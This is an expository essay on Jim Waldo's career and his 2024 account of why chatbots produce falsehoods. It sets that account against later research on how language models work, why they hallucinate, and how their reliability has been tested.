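# Jim Waldo on the limits of large language models and on AI policy

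## Who Jim Waldo is and where he has spoken about AI

Jim Waldo is an American computer scientist who trained as a philosopher and linguist, built software in industry for about thirty years, and now teaches computer science and technology policy at Harvard. Programmers know him mainly for his work on distributed systems, software whose parts run on many computers at once. Since 2023 he has also spoken and written about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His main text on them is a 2024 article in which he and a Harvard student, Soline Boussard, explain why chatbots so often state falsehoods in convincing prose. He has published much less on how governments should regulate AI.

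### Training and career

Waldo earned three degrees at the University of Utah, a bachelor's in philosophy (1973) and master's degrees in linguistics (1975) and philosophy (1976). He finished his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Truth-value gaps in natural language*, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1980. A sentence has a truth-value gap when it makes sense but is neither true nor false. The standard example is "The present king of France is bald", which some philosophers consider neither true nor false because France has no king.

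After a year at Hampshire College, Waldo left academic life and joined a startup as a programmer. On his Harvard blog, he wrote that most of the content of philosophy had seemed uninteresting to him, which might be why he was no longer a philosopher, but that the techniques of analytic philosophy "have served me well as a computer engineer and scientist". He related this to the distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. He thought a student of any field has to learn its facts, but that learning how its practitioners attack a problem matters far more.

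In 1985 he moved to Apollo Computer, an engineering workstation maker that Hewlett-Packard bought in 1989. There he led the design of the first Object Request Broker, software that lets a program on one machine call code running on another. According to *James Waldo*, a profile by the Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, he also helped get it into the first specification of CORBA, an industry standard for such calls. He worked at Sun Microsystems from 1992 to 2010. He was lead architect of Jini, a Java system that let programs and devices on a network find one another and share services, and later technical lead of Project Darkstar, which handled server-side computing for online games with very many players. He holds more than 50 patents.

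His part in Java itself is easy to overstate. Winthrop House's *Jim Waldo*, a short profile by one of Harvard's undergraduate residences, describes him as one of the designers of the language and its environment. The Shorenstein Center describes him more modestly as an early member of Sun's Java organisation. On his blog, Waldo credited his colleague James Gosling with the core language and libraries. Still, he was close enough to the work to invite Harvard students to tell him which Java feature they hated most, promising to explain how it came about.

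Sun made him a Distinguished Engineer. He says managers could not grant that rank until engineers who already held it had reviewed the candidate's technical work, and that people compared the process to getting tenure.

### His posts at Harvard

Waldo left Sun for VMware, where he designed cloud systems for a year, and joined Harvard's senior staff in 2011. He has been chief technology officer (CTO) of two different bodies there. The university appointed him its CTO effective June 6 of that year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *SEAS Professor of the Practice Jim Waldo named University CTO*, the job covered the architecture and implementation of the technology that Harvard uses for research, teaching and administration. He was the first person to hold the job.

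He described part of the work as being a "technology canary", someone who notices early which changes are about to disrupt everybody else's job. He gave the example of Harvard's financial aid office, which had put an online calculator of college costs on Amazon's servers. The site drew about 300,000 hits in a month, and Amazon charged 63 cents. Waldo concluded that Harvard had to work out which of its other systems could move off its own machines.

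He later became CTO of Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). According to his Harvard biography, he held the university-wide post before the one at SEAS. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, still has an outdated biography online that lists him in the university-wide post.

In 2026, Harvard Kennedy School's *HKS Faculty List* includes Waldo among the senior faculty, not the emeriti, as Professor of the Practice of Public Policy at the Kennedy School and Gordon McKay Professor of the Practice of Computer Science at Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Harvard uses "professor of the practice" for people who made their name in a profession. The biographies that call him CTO of SEAS are undated, so only the two professorships are safe to give as his current posts.

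### His statements on AI

Four texts make up the core of Waldo's record on AI and machine learning.

- November 2017, a working-group report. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked when the law should require AI systems to explain their decisions. They wrote on behalf of a group of ten legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists that met at the Berkman Klein Center, and Waldo was one of the ten.
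- November 2019, a research article. Waldo and Michelle Vaccaro tested how an algorithm's risk score changes people's guesses about whether a defendant will commit another crime. The list on Harvard University's *Publications* page has it under the title *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgement*. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.
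- April 7, 2023, an interview. For Harvard Online's *Jim and Mike on the Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT* (2023), Waldo and Michael D. Smith, who teaches a course on data privacy with him, answered questions about ChatGPT some four months after OpenAI had released it.
- 2024, a magazine article. Waldo and Boussard (2024), in *GPTs and Hallucination*, gave an account of why chatbots produce false statements and tried it out on four of them. Boussard was then a master's student in data science.

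Bibliographies list the 2024 article under either 2024 or 2025 because Waldo and Boussard published it twice. It first appeared in *Queue* (volume 22, number 4), the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine for working software engineers, and then in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2025. Waldo was on the editorial boards of both magazines when the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote its undated profile, EPIC's *James Waldo*.

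His other publications on technology policy are about other technologies. In 2020 and 2021, he and Amy Robinson wrote three articles for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The articles covered contact tracing during the pandemic, the load on the internet in 2020, and network neutrality. Coursalytics, a site for people choosing executive courses, lists talks by him on a page titled *Jim Waldo*. They include a keynote at the 2016 Data for Policy conference, a lecture on the ethics of the internet of things, and a short recording about *Leading in Artificial Intelligence*, a Kennedy School programme on AI and policy. He helps to present the programme, but that doesn't show which policies he favours.

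Nearly everything Waldo has written about language models is in the 2024 article. He gave two more answers about them in the interview, the longer one about writing code with ChatGPT. Neither text contains a proposal for a law or a regulator, but Waldo and Boussard advise users to be careful with answers on obscure or contested subjects. The 2019 experiments matter for courts that use risk scores, though Vaccaro and Waldo ended by asking for better research rather than a rule.

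That leaves the 2017 report as the only text here on how to regulate AI. It came out five years before ChatGPT, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues were writing about other systems, such as those that reject loan applications, steer cars or advise doctors. Ten people wrote it together, and it doesn't separate Waldo's opinions from the group's. The texts here therefore contain his full argument about chatbots but little evidence of what he thinks governments should do about AI, and there is reason to be wary of commentators who attribute further policy views to him.

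### How a language model works

Judging Waldo's argument requires knowing roughly how developers make a language model and what they add to turn it into a chatbot.

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers run an enormous amount of text through it, and a training procedure adjusts it to improve its predictions. They don't write in grammar rules or facts by hand. They use whatever text they can find, and Waldo and Boussard point out that the internet has supplied a great deal of it, in many languages.

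The first step is to cut the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The word "ship" is usually one token, while a long or rare word breaks into several. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own number, and the model works with these numbers rather than letters.

The model then guesses the next token. For the sentence "The ship sailed into the harbour", with "harbour" treated as a single token, the model receives "The ship sailed into the" and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand or more. The training procedure then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "harbour" a probability of 10 percent, the penalty is −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. At 50 percent it would be about 0.7, and at 100 percent it would be zero. The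 procedure calculates which way to change each adjustable number in the model to shrink the penalty slightly, changes them all, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

Those adjustable numbers are called parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. By the end of training, they hold what the model has picked up from its training text, including grammar, style, and many facts and errors. The model has no separate database of facts, although it can often reproduce a passage that appeared many times in training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, but Waldo and Boussard report the best guesses as 13 trillion tokens of training text and 1.75 trillion parameters.

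Their explanation contains one mistake that could confuse a newcomer. They write that each parameter defines a dimension of the space in which the model places its tokens. In fact, a model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space, and the length of that list sets the number of dimensions. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list had 12,288 entries, while the model had 175 billion parameters. The mistake has little effect on the rest of the article, because its argument depends on how likely words are to follow one another, not on the size of the space.

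The model writes by repeating the same prediction step. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, usually with a little randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to predict the next token, and it can produce a whole essay this way.

A model that has had only this training is poor at conversation. It may well follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it again, in a stage called post-training. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, the developers can reward the model for correct answers without using human raters.

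Waldo and Boussard say little about post-training. They treat the "guardrails" that companies kept adding to their chatbots as something on top of the model. Some guardrails do work that way, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, but post-training changes the model's parameters. After it, the model's most probable answer is no longer simply the most probable continuation of the text on the internet.

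The last distinction is between the model and the application. ChatGPT is an application. When a user types a question, the application adds the company's standing instructions and the earlier conversation before it, sends all of this text to a language model, and displays the reply. The model has no memory between messages, so the application resends the conversation each time. The application may also search the web or run a calculation and send the result to the model as more text. The company can change the instructions or the model without changing the application's name.

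Waldo and Boussard use "GPT" to mean an application of this sort. The letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network these models use. OpenAI also uses the letters in its product names. When Waldo and Boussard write that a GPT got something wrong, they mean the whole chatbot, so the error may come from the model, a web page the application fetched, or an instruction the user never sees.

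## Waldo's account of why chatbots are right or wrong

Waldo and Boussard explain that a language model continues text with words that are likely to come next. Philosophers, following the logician Alfred Tarski, often say that the sentence "Grass is green" is true because grass is green. A chatbot produces the sentence because "green" is the word that most often follows "grass is" in its training text. The actual colour of grass plays no part, and Waldo and Boussard write that the choice of the next word "has nothing to do with its semantic meaning".

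On this view, a model produces false statements in the same way as true ones, so the false ones need no special explanation. The question about chatbots is then "Why do they get anything right at all?" rather than why they hallucinate.

### What "likely" means

Before choosing a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

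p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose only three words could follow "grass is", with invented scores of 3, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| brown | 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
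| always | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, and 20.1 divided by 23.8 is 0.84. At temperature 2 the formula halves every score before taking the exponentials, so "always" (as in "grass is always greener") comes up about one time in seven instead of one in 24.

Waldo and Boussard use temperature to explain why a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one week to the next. They add that a little randomness makes the text sound more human than always choosing the most likely word would. Temperature never changes how the possible words rank by likelihood. If the training text had made "brown" the most likely word, a lower temperature would only make the chatbot say "brown" more consistently, so getting the same answer ten times is poor evidence that it is true.

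### From authority to the crowd

Waldo and Boussard explain why chatbots are so often right by discussing epistemic trust, the grounds on which people accept a statement as true. People once appealed to ancient authors such as Aristotle, or to religion. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon argued for knowledge from experiment, and René Descartes for knowledge derived by logic and mathematics from first principles. Modern science grew out of these ideas. Researchers publish a result along with their method, and other experts review both. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Waldo and Boussard add that this process works well when researchers extend an accepted theory but badly when somebody wants to replace it.

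The web then added crowdsourcing. Reddit's readers vote answers up. On Wikipedia, editors with a good record on the site have more say over what stays on the page, regardless of their degrees. Waldo and Boussard see GPTs as the next step, in which the crowd is everyone who has ever asked or answered a question on the internet, and the co-occurrence of words replaces the vote.

This last step loses much of what made crowdsourcing trustworthy. By their own description, a crowd reaches its answer because people argue until they more or less agree. Nobody argues during a training run, and the sources aren't weighted equally. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, OpenAI sampled more often from sources it considered better, so the training run went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of a far larger collection of filtered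 web pages. Some of the "consensus" in GPT-3 therefore came from OpenAI's choices.

Readers also can't inspect this crowd. A sceptical reader of Wikipedia can open the edit history or follow a footnote, but a bare chatbot answer comes with neither. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviewed the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concluded that chatbots pose a new problem. Hila (2025), in *The epistemological consequences of llms*, accepts that language models pass on knowledge that other people have justified, but argues that they lack reflective knowledge, which includes a grasp of why a claim is justified. Hila worries that people who rely on them will lose that grasp too.

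### Why the crowd is often right

Waldo and Boussard attribute the crowd's accuracy to how people use language. People mostly use it to describe the world to one another, and they try to be accurate, since talk would be useless if everyone misled everyone else all the time. The most likely way to finish a sentence is therefore often a true one.

They compare this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. That idea is hard to reconcile with what they said about grass. If meaning is use, and the model has learned how people use words, then its choice of the next word has quite a lot to do with meaning. Wittgenstein also had more than text in mind. In one of his first examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings him one. The linguist J. R. Firth's line that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" is a closer precedent.

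They draw on another philosopher, John L. Austin, to explain why the method fails. People do many things with language besides describing. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" is making a promise. People also argue, mislead, tell stories and invent metaphors, and developers train models on all of it.

Waldo and Boussard therefore predicted that errors would cluster on obscure or controversial subjects, and they tested this on four chatbots in 2024. On an obscure subject, the model has too little text to go on. On a controversial one, it may have plenty, but the text is contradictory and it can be hard to say what the correct answer is. Their reasoning also implies a third source of error that their prediction omits. A chatbot that follows the consensus will repeat popular misconceptions, because there is a lot of text about them and most of it agrees.

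### Does predicting words rule out representing facts?

Waldo and Boussard picture the model as a space in which words that tend to occur together lie close together. This picture describes only a small part of the model, though their mistake about the size of the space obscures this. GPT-3, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, used some 600 million parameters for its embeddings, well under 1 percent of the total. Nearly all the other parameters are in the 96 layers that turn a string of embeddings into scores for the next token.

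Only experiments can show what those layers compute, because a training objective specifies what developers reward but not how the model achieves it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to fill in the missing word.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced parts of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They worked with "features", patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched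 on those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But a table of which words follow which would have no intermediate Texas step to replace, so "nothing to do with" the facts is too strong.

The same researchers also studied hallucination, and their first result fits Waldo's account. Outside the chat format, they gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball". The model had no information about any Michael Batkin, but the name of a sport usually follows "plays the sport of".

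In the chat format, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to post-training and to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess.

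This mechanism also produced an error that the prediction about obscure subjects would not lead us to expect. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though the model had no paper associated with the name. So a half-familiar subject may be more likely to produce a wrong answer than a wholly obscure one, at least for a model with this sort of post-training.

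Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases that worked, and that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a simplified stand-in for the model. They report that some interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan.

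### Maps, orbits and board games

A model can link Dallas to Texas without having a coherent picture of how places relate to each other. Researchers call such a picture a world model, and the evidence that language models have one is mixed. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that they do, using the board game Othello. A model trained only on lists of moves represented the whole board in its internal activity, and a simple decoder could recover the board from that activity with more than 99 percent accuracy.

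Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, has found reasons for doubt. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal, and one model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map that the models' directions implied, it included streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

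That model handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. At 10 percent, it fell to 6 percent. A model trained on random wanderings did far better, with about half its routes still valid when the researchers overrode three quarters of its turns. So the kind of training text makes a large difference, although even this model's map was incoherent.

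Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeated the exercise with planets. Their model predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the law behind its answers. Instead of Newton's law of gravitation, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. They also returned to Othello, where some models got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. Those models had kept about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move, which is roughly what someone who agrees with Waldo would expect.

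These were small models trained on a single kind of sequence, and general chatbots are trained on far more. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that even small language models beat people at keeping track of things in stories. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that what models pick up from a prompt is often present in their internal activity but has little effect on their answers, and that frontier reasoning models do better, though imperfectly. On this evidence, models do represent some facts, but patchily, and those representations can break down when the task changes.

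### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics is a harder test for the consensus account, because an open conjecture has no known proof for a model to repeat. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed one about polynomials with many yes-or-no variables. If such a polynomial has degree d, and its value always lies between 0 and 1 with variance v (a measure of how much the value varies), they conjectured that there is a variable which, when flipped, changes the value on average by at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are.

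The conjecture bears on whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after T looks is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until little uncertainty remains, which rules out an exponential advantage on these questions.

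In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed the proof during the third day of a run. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step.

A chatbot that repeated majority opinion could have said that the conjecture was probably true, since most specialists doubted that such quantum speedups existed. But it could not have supplied the proof, because experts had published only special cases, and a 2019 attempt at the full conjecture had turned out to be wrong. The new proof draws heavily on published ideas, including work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang and by David Reimer, but the system combined them into an argument that no crowd had agreed on or even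 seen. So "the consensus of the training text" is wrong as a description of everything these systems can do.

Post-training is part of the explanation. Suppose developers have a model attempt a problem a hundred times, and a program marks each attempt. Ninety-five repeat a common mistake and five are right. Training then raises the probability of the steps in those five, even if those steps are rare on the internet. The model still draws each token using the same formula as in the "grass is" example, but the scores now depend on what passes the check as well as on what people usually write. A run of several days also allows more trial and error than a single chatbot reply. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's own software contributed and how much came from the model.

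### Reliability and understanding

Waldo and Boussard claim that chatbots are unreliable on certain subjects and that a chatbot's choice of words has nothing to do with meaning. These two claims need separate answers.

On reliability, Waldo's best reply is to ask why anybody believes the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood it, but trusted it because Lean had certified it and human experts had understood it. His reasons were therefore logic and expert review, which are the older grounds in Waldo's history of trust.

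Most questions people ask a chatbot have no automatic checker like Lean. A model can't work out by reasoning who wrote a little-known physics paper, so it must have learned the names in training or look them up. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that hallucination will persist as long as next-token prediction remains at the core of these models, even though OpenAI reported large reductions with GPT-5. The reliability claim therefore holds in a narrower form, that errors are most likely where the training text is sparse or conflicting and nothing checks the answer.

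The claim about meaning is harder to defend, and its best empirical support comes from Barenholtz (2026), *World Properties without World Models*. Earlier researchers had decoded the coordinates of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2 and taken this as evidence that the model had something like a map. Barenholtz tried the same with static word vectors, which are fixed records of which words each word tends to appear near, and used no language model. The vectors for the words in a place's name, averaged together, accounted for about half of the variation in coordinates. Vectors for the places themselves, built from Wikipedia, accounted for 79 percent, compared with about 90 percent for Llama-2.

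Word association alone thus recovers a surprising amount of the map, but imprecisely. The median error was 2,448 kilometres with the Wikipedia vectors and 758 with Llama-2. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and leaves aside experiments in which researchers change a model's internal activity and observe its output. The swap of Texas for California was one such experiment, and Waldo would still have to explain its result.

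He could avoid that dispute with an argument from philosophy. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what words mean on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intends. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentences mean. Readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those sentences. This view would suit Waldo, except that they also deny that relations between concepts are enough to supply meaning, so he would have to give up the comparison with Wittgenstein.

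Waldo could keep his view by using a distinction, which Søgaard also uses, between inferential and referential meaning. Inferential meaning is how expressions relate to one another, as when buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential meaning ties words to things in the world. Waldo could say that language models have only inferential meaning, since a model has learned how "green" relates to other words but has never encountered grass. Søgaard disagrees. The structures inside language models resemble those that other systems build from images or other languages, closely enough for researchers to match up words across languages without a dictionary, and Søgaard counts this resemblance as at least a weak kind of reference.

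Some philosophers treat chatbots as a special case because people's feedback during post-training connects them to human speakers. Søgaard objects that if a model were already so good that the feedback changed nothing, two identical copies, one with feedback and one without, would differ in whether they understood anything. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Waldo makes a similar point about the lawn, and finding a feature for Texas inside a model does not answer it.

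## What Waldo found when he used and tested chatbots

### ChatGPT as a programming partner

In his April 2023 interview with Harvard Online, Waldo said that he used ChatGPT as a "second" in pair programming, where two programmers work on the same code and check each other. He would describe what he wanted and let ChatGPT write a first version. He might then go through several more versions, because he didn't think it was much of a programmer, though he thought it had a wide knowledge of libraries (packages of ready-made code). He was also impressed that it flagged which parts of its code might be wrong, but he gave no count of how often these warnings were right or how many mistakes it missed.

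His low opinion of AI programming is now out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model scored 53.3 percent on the main part of FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks that also requires production-quality code.

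Waldo praised ChatGPT's knowledge of software libraries, but even recent models sometimes invent them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that when five recent models named a software package, the package did not exist in 3.6 to 5.0 percent of cases. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. If no one has published a package under that name, the installation fails and the programmer soon discovers the mistake. No such failure exposes a false quotation or citation, and Waldo tested chatbots on those a year after praising ChatGPT.

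### Five prompts and four chatbots

Waldo and Boussard had predicted that chatbots would make more errors on obscure or controversial subjects. To test this, they used Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Llama was open source, so they could track any changes to it. The two versions of ChatGPT were popular, and Gemini was an alternative to OpenAI's products. After trying a broad range of topics, they settled on five prompts.

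| Prompt | Why they chose it |
|---|---|
| "Give me 2 papers about ferroelectrics polarization and cite them." | Obscure subject |
| "What are four uncommon quotes by Barack Obama?" | Politically sensitive and deliberately uncommon |
| Explain how Tolstoy and Dostoevsky inform Putin's justifications for invading Ukraine | Complex, obscure and possibly controversial |
| "In three words, climate change is ..." | Controversial subject |
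| "Complete this sentence: Israelis are ..." | Politically sensitive |

Ferroelectrics are materials with a built-in electric polarisation that an electric field can reverse.

They gave each prompt to each chatbot every week from March 27 to April 29, 2024, both in one continuing chat and in separate chats. They don't report a total, but five weekly rounds with five prompts, four chatbots and two kinds of chat would make about 200 answers.

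### What the chatbots answered

The chatbots did worst on citations. All four got the format right, but complete citations were rarely accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 at first credited papers to "John Doe" and "Jane Smith", then after a couple of weeks began crediting them to real materials scientists who had not written them. ChatGPT-4 was sometimes right, and sometimes reported trouble reaching Google Scholar. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini also credited papers to groups of people who had published together but had not written those papers.

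Waldo and Boussard explain this by the way the names of regular co-authors appear together in the literature. Once a model has produced one name, it is likely to produce the next, whatever the title of the paper. They don't say how often this happened. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier count by William Walters and Esther Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18 percent. Many of the made-up references also combined real authors with invented titles.

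Both versions of ChatGPT consistently gave accurate Obama quotations. Llama kept repeating its quotations, most of which were inaccurate. Gemini referred the user to Google Search in every week but one. That week, one of the quotations it gave was from the comedian Craig Ferguson, who had mentioned Obama earlier in the same monologue. ChatGPT-4 cited Bored Panda, an entertainment site, for three of its quotations.

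Asked about Putin and the novelists, ChatGPT-4 gave a sensible answer, while Gemini again answered in only one of the weeks. Llama only sometimes warned against explaining political actions by literary influences.

When asked about climate change, ChatGPT-3.5 reliably gave three words, while Llama sometimes gave one word or a full sentence. One of ChatGPT-4's words was "solvable", which some scientists might dispute, but Waldo and Boussard thought it reflected the wider discussion online. Another time, ChatGPT-4 displayed two answers for the user to choose the more accurate one. Companies can use such choices in post-training.

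When the prompt about Israelis followed the one about climate change in the same chat, ChatGPT-3.5 again answered in three words, although the new prompt didn't ask for that. The application had resent the earlier conversation to the model, including the phrase "In three words" from the first prompt.

### What the test supports

Waldo and Boussard published no scoring table, so readers can't calculate an error rate for any of the prompts. A reader made a similar complaint in *CACM 2025-01*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum. Some results are missing, such as how ChatGPT-3.5 answered the question about Putin.

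Waldo and Boussard acknowledge that the products also changed during the run, and say that only Llama stayed close to a plain language model. Llama gave the most consistent answers and generally the worst, but it used an early model, so its age may explain the difference. ChatGPT-4 reported trouble with Google Scholar, which suggests that it was searching the web at least some of the time, though chatbots can make up such reports. If it was searching, the test mixed what the model had learned with what its search tool could find.

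The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The questions about Obama and Putin combine obscurity with politics, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one caused it. The prompts included no easy, uncontroversial question for comparison. "Israelis are" has no correct completion, so it is hard to say what a factual error would be. Only the ferroelectrics prompt tests obscurity on its own, and no prompt tests controversy on its own with a question that has a known answer.

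The citation results do support the prediction about obscure subjects, and so does a much larger test. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. They used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. Their error score is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of different names on the real and generated lists combined. If a paper has four authors and the model names two of them plus two invented ones, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

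For papers with at most two citations, every model's average score was above 0.98. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Materials science, which includes ferroelectrics, was one of the two worst fields, so Waldo and Boussard had picked a hard subject.

But a lack of training text is only part of the explanation. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among four author lists, it scored 79 percent on even the least cited papers after a correction for guessing, far better than chance. The model had retained something about these papers that it couldn't produce unaided. When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, it did worse but still well above chance. That fits the confusion between co-authors that Waldo and Boussard saw.

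Obscurity also does not matter equally in every task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was in hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it. This is weak evidence against Waldo, because discharge summaries may be a poor guide to what is in the training text, but it is a reason not to treat his prediction as a general law.

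The 2024 test gives little support to Waldo's prediction about controversial subjects. He and Boussard conclude that chatbots struggle with such subjects, but they also report that the chatbots handled polarising topics "more meticulously". *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) provides better evidence. Four models answered questions about political news, and their errors clustered on subjects such as presidential elections, immigration and gun control. But news about these subjects also changes quickly, so controversy may not be the cause.

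### Why models guess

Waldo and Boussard explain why a chatbot has little information about an obscure subject, but not why it answers anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, covering the initial training on text and then post-training.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So about one birthday question in five will concern somebody whose birthday the model has never seen. A model trained to imitate its text will tend to give a date for that person too, and only one of the possible dates is right.

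A fact seen once is therefore mainly a gauge of how many facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. Initial training tends to keep δ small, because correcting the mismatch lowers the training penalty. A program that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and be a poor model of its training text.

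This supports Waldo's point about obscurity and quantifies it. It also shows that his explanation makes unnecessary assumptions. The proof doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time, and it applies even if every sentence in the training text is true. The lies, stories and metaphors that Waldo and Boussard point to can add errors, but errors would occur without them.

Chatbots also make some errors on questions that are neither obscure nor controversial. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Counting letters is difficult for a model that processes text as tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

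Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Waldo and Boussard treated abstention similarly when they described Gemini as "unable to answer" the Obama question, although it sent the user to a search engine, which is better than inventing a quotation.

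Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If the instructions are to answer only when more than 90 percent confident, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent confident would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to abstain.

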